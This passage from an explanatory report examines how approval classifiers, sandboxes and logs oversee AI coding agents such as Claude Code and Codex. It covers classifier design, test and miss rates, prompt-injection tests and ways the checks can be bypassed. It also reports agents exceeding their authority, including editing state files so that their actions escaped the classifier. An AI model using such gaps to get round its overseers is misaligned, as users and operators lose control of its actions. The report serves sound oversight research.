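| 1. Read `package.json` | No | Not applicable |
| 2. `npm install` | Yes | The command, and a default exception for packages the project already lists |
| 3. Run the tests | Yes | The command, but not the code of tests that already existed |
| 4. Edit a source file | No | Not applicable |
| 5. `npm run dev &` | Yes | The command and the edit from step 4 |

If the edit in step 4 added code that sent customers' card numbers to an outside server, auto mode would allow the edit without checking it. Anthropic skips these edits because the user can review them later in the project's version history. The classifier may still catch the code later, because one of its default rules covers committing or pushing code that would send sensitive data elsewhere.

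The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model reads the proposed action, is instructed to lean towards blocking, and writes a single token, yes or no. If it flags the action, the model reads the same material again and reasons in writing before it decides. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first's computation. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this in March, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

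The user can't clear a block from a "hard deny" rule. The built-in hard deny rule covers sending private data to outsiders. The user can clear a block from a "soft deny" rule by naming the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

Subagents get extra checks. The classifier reviews the task that the main agent delegates, each action the subagent takes, and the finished work. The delegated task needs review because, in the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction looks like a message from the user. Without that review, a task the user never wanted would appear authorised.

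### What the classifier can read

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` instructions and Claude's tool calls, except simple lookups such as file reads. The client leaves out what Claude wrote to the user and everything the tools returned.

Anthropic withholds Claude's prose from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a command. For example, an agent might write that a user "implicitly approved" a deletion, and a classifier that read this could allow the deletion. Tool results are also withheld because they can contain a prompt injection, meaning instructions that someone has planted in a file or web page to redirect the agent. If a README tells the agent to post the contents of `.env` to a web address, the classifier receives the resulting command but not the README text.

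Anthropic found that also showing the classifier Claude's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching when the agent had exceeded what the user authorised. The classifier had the lowest miss rate when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Withholding results from the classifier can prevent it from checking where part of a command came from. For example, if the user says "cancel my job", and Claude looks up a list of jobs and then tries to cancel job `abc123`, the classifier can't determine whether that identifier came from the list or Claude made it up.

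Some commands also can't be judged from their text alone. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, which matters only if there are any. `git push` might send confidential code to a private repository or a public one. After a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic began giving the classifier selected facts about the user's environment, including the state of the Git repository and whether the destination of a push is public.

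Before a command that could discard work, the client now runs `git status` itself and tells the classifier whether there are uncommitted changes. It is less clear how the classifier determines a repository's visibility. Anthropic's August announcement says the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Its configuration guide says the classifier assumes a repository is private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or the conversation contains evidence that the classifier can read. If Claude runs a command to look up the repository's visibility, the client strips the output from its requests to the classifier, so the classifier can't use it.

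The classifier also blocks pushes if a user writes "don't push until I've reviewed this". But it rereads the conversation for each check, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes that message. Compaction would not remove a permission rule in the settings file.

### Planted instructions and repeated blocks

Claude still reads the tool results, so they need a separate check. A detector on Anthropic's servers scans file contents, web pages and command output before they reach Claude. The server adds a warning next to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent, but Claude still receives the suspicious text and has to act on the warning.

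Truncation does little harm here, because the model can't follow an instruction in lines that the client never sent. The scan happens too late to prevent harm that a command does without the model's help, such as an install script stealing a key in step 2.

When the approval classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block usually leads to one more attempt rather than ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

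In a non-interactive run, nobody is there to answer that question. In March, Claude Code ended the process at this point. It now skips the blocked action and lets Claude continue, so an overnight job can keep looking for other approaches after 20 blocks.

### Anthropic's tests

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first column below gives the share of harmless actions it blocked, and the other two give the share of harmful actions it missed.

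| | 10,000 real tool calls, wrongly blocked | 52 real cases of overreach, missed | 1,000 synthetic data thefts, missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts wrongly blocked calls from about 850 to 40, but it also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% is a rough estimate because it represents about nine missed cases out of 52. A random sample of that size would give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic instead collected the cases from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. This excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might also be more likely to miss.

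In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project), the classifier treated this as consent to a force push.

The August announcement compares the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

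The classifier blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. Both missed the remaining 110. The classifier blocked about the same share of dangerous commands throughout a session, but testers rejected about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

This is good evidence that people stop reading permission prompts, but weaker evidence about how carefully developers protect their own work, because the testers were in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for this experiment, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands each side would have stopped.

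Anthropic then looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was as serious as damaging a live system, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

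The exercise with Apollo used synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without approval checks, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models. Because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack, this test provides little evidence of what auto mode would do if a model were fooled.

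Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompting. However, he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a second package before running the tests. If the second package steals data, he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent it.

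### Independent tests

Anthropic ran or commissioned all the tests above. Outside researchers have since published much less flattering results, though under harder or less typical conditions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks where the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope wasn't. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went beyond the user's authority. This was partly because its classifier never reviewed 93 of the 253 actions, which were edits to project files. When the usual command-line program for a clean-up task was missing, agents often edited the underlying state files instead, which had the same effect without going through the classifier.

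On the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous cases, so their rates don't contradict Anthropic's figures for ordinary traffic. The version they tested lacked Git status and the other local facts, which Anthropic added later.

In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined harm hidden in the programs that a command runs. It introduced 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version that had the same request and command. In one dangerous task, the user asks the agent to run `make migrate` to update a database. The migration also deletes three tables, but this isn't visible in the command.

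In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the agent had no approval check. On a separate set of 682 tasks, the rates were 14.8% and 19.7%. These runs used a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results are better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product Anthropic sells.

The twins are another case of different histories with the same transcript, so a classifier that reads only the text can't tell them apart. Wu and colleagues gave an approval model the whole conversation but no information about what the command did. It let fewer harmful commands through, but also blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

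The researchers' own system, Caper, first runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment with the network disconnected. It gives the approval model a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it attempted. In the migration example, the report shows the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB. If the approval model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. When the researchers replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper inside Claude Code, the share of dangerous tasks ending in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. Caper wrongly blocked 2% of the matching harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode.

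A trial run can't undo a message that has already left the machine, so Caper disconnects the network. A malicious program could also detect the trial and do nothing harmful until the real run.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem with the Trajectory Labs test, in which the model rarely proposed the harmful action. The researchers gave proposed calls directly to five defences, including auto mode, whether or not an agent would have made those calls. In one task, the agent is supposed to raise a rent payment, and the researchers also test whether the defence would allow a call that redirects a different payment to an attacker. The defences differed widely in how many unnecessary actions they would have allowed, and neither their attack success rates nor their success at ordinary tasks predicted these differences.

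Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher also reported getting past auto mode in a few small trials, and that Anthropic closed the report as informative.

### Auto-review in Codex

According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox by default, where the operating system normally limits them to the current workspace and network access is off. A command that stays within those limits runs without review. If the agent needs to go beyond them, the client asks for approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends this request to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user.

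| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, web fetches and outside tools | Actions that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly at the edge of the sandbox |
| Evidence | User messages, tool calls, project instructions and selected local facts | User messages, the model's visible messages, tool calls and tool results |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Ends the turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
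| User's override | Can clear most blocks by naming the action | Can approve one retry, which the reviewer may still deny |

In the example session, `npm install` would need review because it uses the network. The tests and the edit could run without review. If a wrong setting directed the tests to the live database on another server, the sandbox would still block the connection, even though no classifier had flagged the danger. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

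OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results, while Anthropic's does not. OpenAI's reviewer can use them to check where a job number came from, but they may include text written by an attacker. It can also occasionally run read-only checks of its own. Neither reviewer receives the main model's hidden reasoning.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's own results. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

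The reviewer approved 99.1% of the sandbox requests that users had approved. Some of its disagreements may have been correct, since people approve many requests without much thought. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections aimed at running code or stealing data. The detection rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the tests also included deletion and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious. They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer.

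The percentages for Codex and Claude Code aren't comparable, because the companies used different cases and review different actions. The Trajectory Labs test gave both products the same attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. This suggests Auto-review stops many injections the model would otherwise follow. But Anthropic commissioned the test, which didn't include either company's browser protections. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

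Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the workspace, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. In the database migration task, for example, the agent could delete the tables from a local file without asking to leave the sandbox.

### Why these checks depend on the client

In Claude Code, the classifier runs on a server, but the client enforces its decision. Originally, the client sent a separate classifier request for each action that needed review. Newer versions can have the server review actions as part of the session's ordinary model requests and return the decision with the response. If no decision arrives, the client denies the action. The user can switch back to separate requests by setting `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_MODE_SERVER=0`.

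In both arrangements, the tool call reaches the user's machine, where a client could ignore the verdict and run the call. The server could prevent this by sending only calls it has approved, but withholding a call would be a refusal.

A user can avoid the classifier without modifying Claude Code, either by pressing a key to leave auto mode or by starting the client in `bypassPermissions`. Leaving auto mode can be the more cautious choice. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto says he leaves auto mode for production systems so that he can check each command himself.

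Users can also rewrite the rules. A user who supplies their own list of hard denies and omits `$defaults` removes the built-in rule against sending private data to outsiders. Claude Code accepts such lists from the user but not from a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise grant itself permission.

Auto mode's classifier mainly checks whether the user wanted the action, which makes sense for a tool that protects users from their agents. The check is less useful against malicious users, because they want the harmful action. The GTG-1002 attackers could have approved every step of their espionage campaign or turned auto mode off. Auto mode would help more if an honest user's agent picked up an instruction from a hostile web page.

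Other clients don't have to use the classifier. Anthropic lets developers who build on its Agent SDK, a toolkit based on Claude Code, choose the permission mode and supply their own approval function. Developers who call the model's API directly have to build any approval step themselves. Codex's source code is public, so a user can remove Auto-review from it and compile the rest.

### Remote settings, updates and minimum versions

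A provider can also change the client's behaviour remotely. Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its servers, and new sessions then start in Manual mode. It also introduces changes gradually through feature flags, which are settings that the client fetches from Anthropic. A session might not fetch them, for example because the user has turned telemetry off.

An organisation's administrator has firmer controls, called managed settings, which can forbid `bypassPermissions`, disable auto mode, or block particular commands before they reach the classifier. In recent versions, a running session leaves auto mode when it receives a new setting that disables the mode. Claude Code also protects its local copy of these settings from casual edits by Claude. These controls apply only in Claude Code, so a developer with another client and a working key would be outside them.

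An update can add a check, as when Anthropic introduced auto mode, but only on machines that install it. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports running Claude Opus 5 with a version of Claude Code from September 2025, which predates auto mode by about six months and has no approval classifier. The old version completed 34 of 45 coding tasks, within one task of the comparison runs on a version a year newer.

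Old versions of Claude Code don't always work with new models. *Permission Denied* (2026) reports that Opus 5 requests failed in version 2.1.206 and that Claude Code didn't recognise the model's name until version 2.1.219, so the paper's set-up had a minimum version in practice. But an even older release worked in the other experiment, so the failure was probably a compatibility problem rather than a rule that Anthropic applied to every old client.

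A provider could reject requests from clients below a certain version. Honest users would then have to update, which would give them the newer checks. But the server would have to identify the version from what the client sent, and a modified client could copy the details of a newer one. The server's only possible penalty would be to refuse the request.

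## What hosted execution and local logs add

The provider can't tell from the requests alone whether a client is reporting truthfully, but other records of the session may exist. An organisation can collect logs from its developers' agents, and a computer's operating system can record what programs do. If the provider runs the computer, it can also observe the session there.

### Running the agent on the provider's machines

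Claude Code and Codex both have hosted versions. In Claude Code on the web, the developer starts a task from a browser, phone or terminal. Anthropic runs the task on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and normally copies the project from GitHub. The agent's commands run on that machine and can continue after the developer closes their laptop.

Outbound internet traffic passes through a proxy, which Anthropic says it uses to log activity for audits and prevent abuse. By default, a session can reach only package registries and other approved sites. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes a similar proxy for Codex's cloud service. Codex's setup scripts have internet access to install dependencies, but the agent has none by default.

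Suppose an install script in step 2 of the example session tries to send a stolen key to an unfamiliar server. If the session runs on the developer's laptop, the provider might receive only npm's one-line summary. In a hosted Claude Code session, the default network rules would block the connection, and Anthropic could have a log of the attempt. The script would also find less to steal, because the machine is new and Anthropic keeps the developer's real GitHub credentials outside it. The script could still read any password the developer had put in an environment variable.

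Codex's cloud service makes secrets available during setup and removes them before the agent starts, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Removing them helps protect them if the agent later follows an instruction planted in a web page. But a malicious package's install script could still steal them during setup, when internet access is also available.

Hosting also closes some of the other gaps. A user can't easily replace the client on a machine the provider manages, although hooks can still run there. After compaction, the user can scroll up in a hosted Claude Code session and read the original messages, so the service still has them. The development server from step 5 can't run unnoticed for weeks, because Anthropic pauses the machine after a few minutes without activity.

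### What hosting leaves out

A provider that runs the machine could record every process and file change, but it may not do so. Anthropic's *Data usage* page mentions audit logging only for network traffic and doesn't specify what those logs contain.

Even the hosted service's list of changes can be incomplete. Before Claude pushes its work to GitHub, the list includes Claude's edits but omits changes made by commands, such as a formatter. After a push, it includes the pushed commits but omits anything that changed later. Anthropic tells users who find a file missing from the list to ask Claude to commit and push.

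Effects on outside systems also remain hard to determine. If the agent deploys the shop application, the proxy could record a connection to the deployment service, but not how many accounts the new version deletes a week later. If the connection is encrypted, a proxy that only relays traffic can record the traffic's destination and size but can't read its content.

A customer can store an API key that Anthropic's proxy adds to a request after it has left the virtual machine, so the proxy must be able to read and change that request. Anthropic routes GitHub operations through a separate proxy, which blocks branch deletions but doesn't limit which branches a push can update, so a push could start a deployment on another company's servers.

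A session in the browser isn't always hosted by the provider. Anthropic's Remote Control lets a developer use the browser to direct an agent on their own computer. An organisation can also run cloud sessions on its own machines, so outbound traffic leaves through its own network. Organisations with zero data retention can't use Claude Code's cloud sessions.

### Session files and OpenTelemetry

Claude Code keeps session transcripts under `~/.claude/projects/` for 30 days by default. Codex CLI also keeps session files in the user's home folder. These files include prompts and tool results without any extra setting, and they stay on the machine unless someone shares them. They mostly repeat what the provider has already received, although Claude Code also saves long command outputs that it didn't send in full.

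An organisation that wants records from many developers can use OpenTelemetry, a standard format for operational logs. It has three kinds of data:

- Metrics are running totals, such as the number of tokens used.
- Events are individual records, such as "a shell command finished after 40 seconds".
- Traces connect related records, so that someone can follow one prompt through the model requests and tool calls it led to.

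Anthropic leaves this export off until the customer configures it, and the data goes to the customer's chosen destination, not to Anthropic. This is separate from the telemetry that Claude Code sends to Anthropic. Even after a customer turns the export on, it leaves out most content:

| Information | Included by default | Setting that adds the content | Size limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | Length | `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Not stated |
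| Claude's replies | Length | `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | 60 KB |
| Commands and other tool arguments | Tool name and input size | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | None for shell commands, about 4,000 characters for other arguments |
| File contents and command output | Result size | `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT`, with traces on | 60 KB |
| Whole requests and responses | Nothing | `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | 60 KB in an event, none in a local file |

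By default, an organisation knows less about a command than the provider does. For step 3, it might learn that a shell command ran for 40 seconds and returned 1,200 bytes. With all these settings on, it would have nearly everything in the model requests. It would not have Claude's reasoning, because Claude Code always removes that from the logged requests and responses.

OpenTelemetry also covers some local activity that the provider may never learn about. Claude Code can record which hooks are active, whether a person or a rule approved each tool call, and when the user switches to a mode with fewer checks. With tool details on, it logs a command's arguments both when it decides whether to allow the command and after the command finishes. If a hook rewrites the command, an investigator may be able to discover the change by comparing the two records.

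These logs still describe the client's actions, so they don't list everything a command does. With tracing on, Claude Code gives each shell command an identifier that links it to the trace. A company could write its deployment script to use this identifier and add its own records, but a malicious install script has no reason to do so.

### Records from the operating system

An operating system can record what a program does without relying on the program to report it. Microsoft's Sysmon, for example, can log each new process on Windows with its full command line and the process that started it. It can also log which process created a file or opened a network connection. Linux's audit system can record programs starting and access to chosen files.

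For step 2, such logs could show that npm started an install script, that the script ran `curl`, and that `curl` contacted an unfamiliar address. This sequence would link the upload to `npm install` rather than to something the developer was doing in another window. File records can also help distinguish the agent's changes from the developer's.

Operating-system logs normally contain no prompts or tool results, but a logged command line can include a password. The logs usually record that a file changed but not its old and new text, and they record an encrypted connection but not its content. The organisation has to choose what to log, and the records stay on the machine unless the organisation forwards them to its security team. To find out why a command ran, the team would have to match the system's records to the agent's by time and command.

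Claude Code's sandbox gives the organisation another place to observe network traffic. Anthropic says the sandbox also covers any programs that a command starts, and sends their traffic through a proxy outside the sandbox. Customers can customise this proxy, so they could use it to log connections as well as restrict them. Claude Code briefly exported a count of the connections the proxy refused, but stopped doing so in version 2.1.312.

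### Comparing requests with file changes

Hagar's test system, called TRACE, records an agent's requests and file changes separately, so an investigator can compare them. It runs on Pi, an open-source agent harness that lets other software observe each stage of the agent loop. TRACE also logs every tool call, and the agent has no information about the logging software.

If someone ran the example session this way, the request would contain the edit from step 4, and the file record would show whether a formatter had changed it afterwards. For step 2, the request would contain npm's summary, and the file record would list what npm had written to the folder. If an install script had also changed the shop's payment code, the file record would include that change but no edit in the request would account for it, so an investigator would know where to look.

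The comparison would miss changes outside the folder, and it would miss a script that read a key and uploaded it without changing a file. Hagar hasn't tested how many hidden changes the comparison would find. TRACE is a research tool, so it doesn't record ordinary Claude Code or Codex sessions. A Claude Code user could make a similar comparison by saving full requests to local files and logging file changes separately.

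Hagar's own experiment shows why logging the request is useful. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections using fixed search results. In some trials, TRACE added a hidden one-sentence memory, such as "The user likes to read" followed by a publisher's name. That publisher then appeared among the first three citations 33 to 39 percentage points more often. Someone who saw only the question and the answer could not have known about the memory, but the logged request included it whenever it was added.

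### The example session from three places

The table below assumes that the session runs on the developer's computer, that the organisation has turned on all the OpenTelemetry content settings, and that the machine logs processes, files and network connections.

| Step | Provider's API | Organisation's OpenTelemetry records | The machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read `package.json` | The file's text | The file's text and how Claude Code allowed the read | The current file, including later changes |
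| 2. `npm install` | The command and npm's summary | The same, plus any hook that ran | The installed files, each install script that ran, and the addresses it contacted |
| 3. Run the tests | The command and the last 20 lines | The same, plus how Claude Code allowed the command | All 4,000 lines in `test.log`, and connections to other servers |
| 4. Edit a source file | The replacement text | The replacement text and whether a hook ran afterwards | The file as it is now, and which programs changed it |
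| 5. `npm run dev &` | The command and a few startup messages | The same | How long the server runs and what it connects to |

In a hosted session, the provider could also collect the records in the last column. But if the tests in step 3 had cleared the live database, the company would still need the database's own records or backups to find out which orders it had lost.

### Storage, exposure and altered records

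Detailed logs can take up far more space than the text the provider receives. If `npm install` writes 30,000 files and the system uses 500 bytes to record each one, the log for that step takes up 15 MB, while the tool result sent to the provider is about 50 bytes.

Saving every model request is also wasteful, because each one repeats the conversation history. If 100 requests each add 1,000 tokens, or about 4 KB, the saved requests total about 20 MB. Requests would also exceed the 60 KB limit on events after about 15 steps. If Claude Code keeps only the beginning of each request, later events could repeat old messages and omit the new ones.

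Hosted execution exposes more of a company's code to the provider because a hosted session starts with a copy of the project, while a local agent sends the files it reads. If Claude Code can't copy the project from GitHub, it may upload the developer's local repository, including the history of every branch. That history can contain a password deleted from the code years ago. On macOS and Linux, but not on Windows, Claude Code leaves out uncommitted changes to files whose names suggest they contain passwords or keys.

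Local logs create a similar risk inside the organisation. Once a company turns on full-content logging, its logs contain prompts, source code and perhaps customer records. Anthropic advises companies to collect command details only in a system approved for such material.

Local records are also easy to alter. A developer can edit or delete a session file, and so can any program running under their account, including a command the agent runs. OpenTelemetry is safer because it sends copies elsewhere during the session, and an administrator can stop developers from changing the destination. But developers can turn the export off unless the administrator locks that setting separately. A downloaded project can also turn it off if nothing else controls the setting. Developers who fully control their computer can disable the operating system's logs too.

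### Whether the provider should receive more

More information would help a provider avoid some serious mistakes. With network records, it could tell whether a trading agent had contacted a real exchange or a simulation on the same computer. It could also detect a malicious package that had contacted the same server from 50 companies, even if each company had noticed only one odd connection.

But most of the accurate logs would come from honest users. The GTG-1002 attackers ran their own software and could have sent false records or none at all. Requiring every developer to upload full logs would therefore expose a lot of honest users' code and provide much weaker evidence about the people the provider most wants to stop. Having more records also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at them. OpenAI had records of its agent's access to the Medicare portal and still took almost two months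 to discover that access.

For honest users, sending a few specific facts would be better. Claude Code already reports to its approval classifier whether a command might discard uncommitted work. A program on the developer's machine could similarly report that an install script had read a private key and then contacted an unknown server, without sending the key or any source code. The developer would have good reason to leave this check on.

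Hosted execution provides better evidence about dishonest users, because they don't control the machine. A provider could allow its riskiest cybersecurity features only in hosted sessions. That would work for testing a public website, but many legitimate security tests happen inside a company's private network, which the provider's machines normally can't reach.
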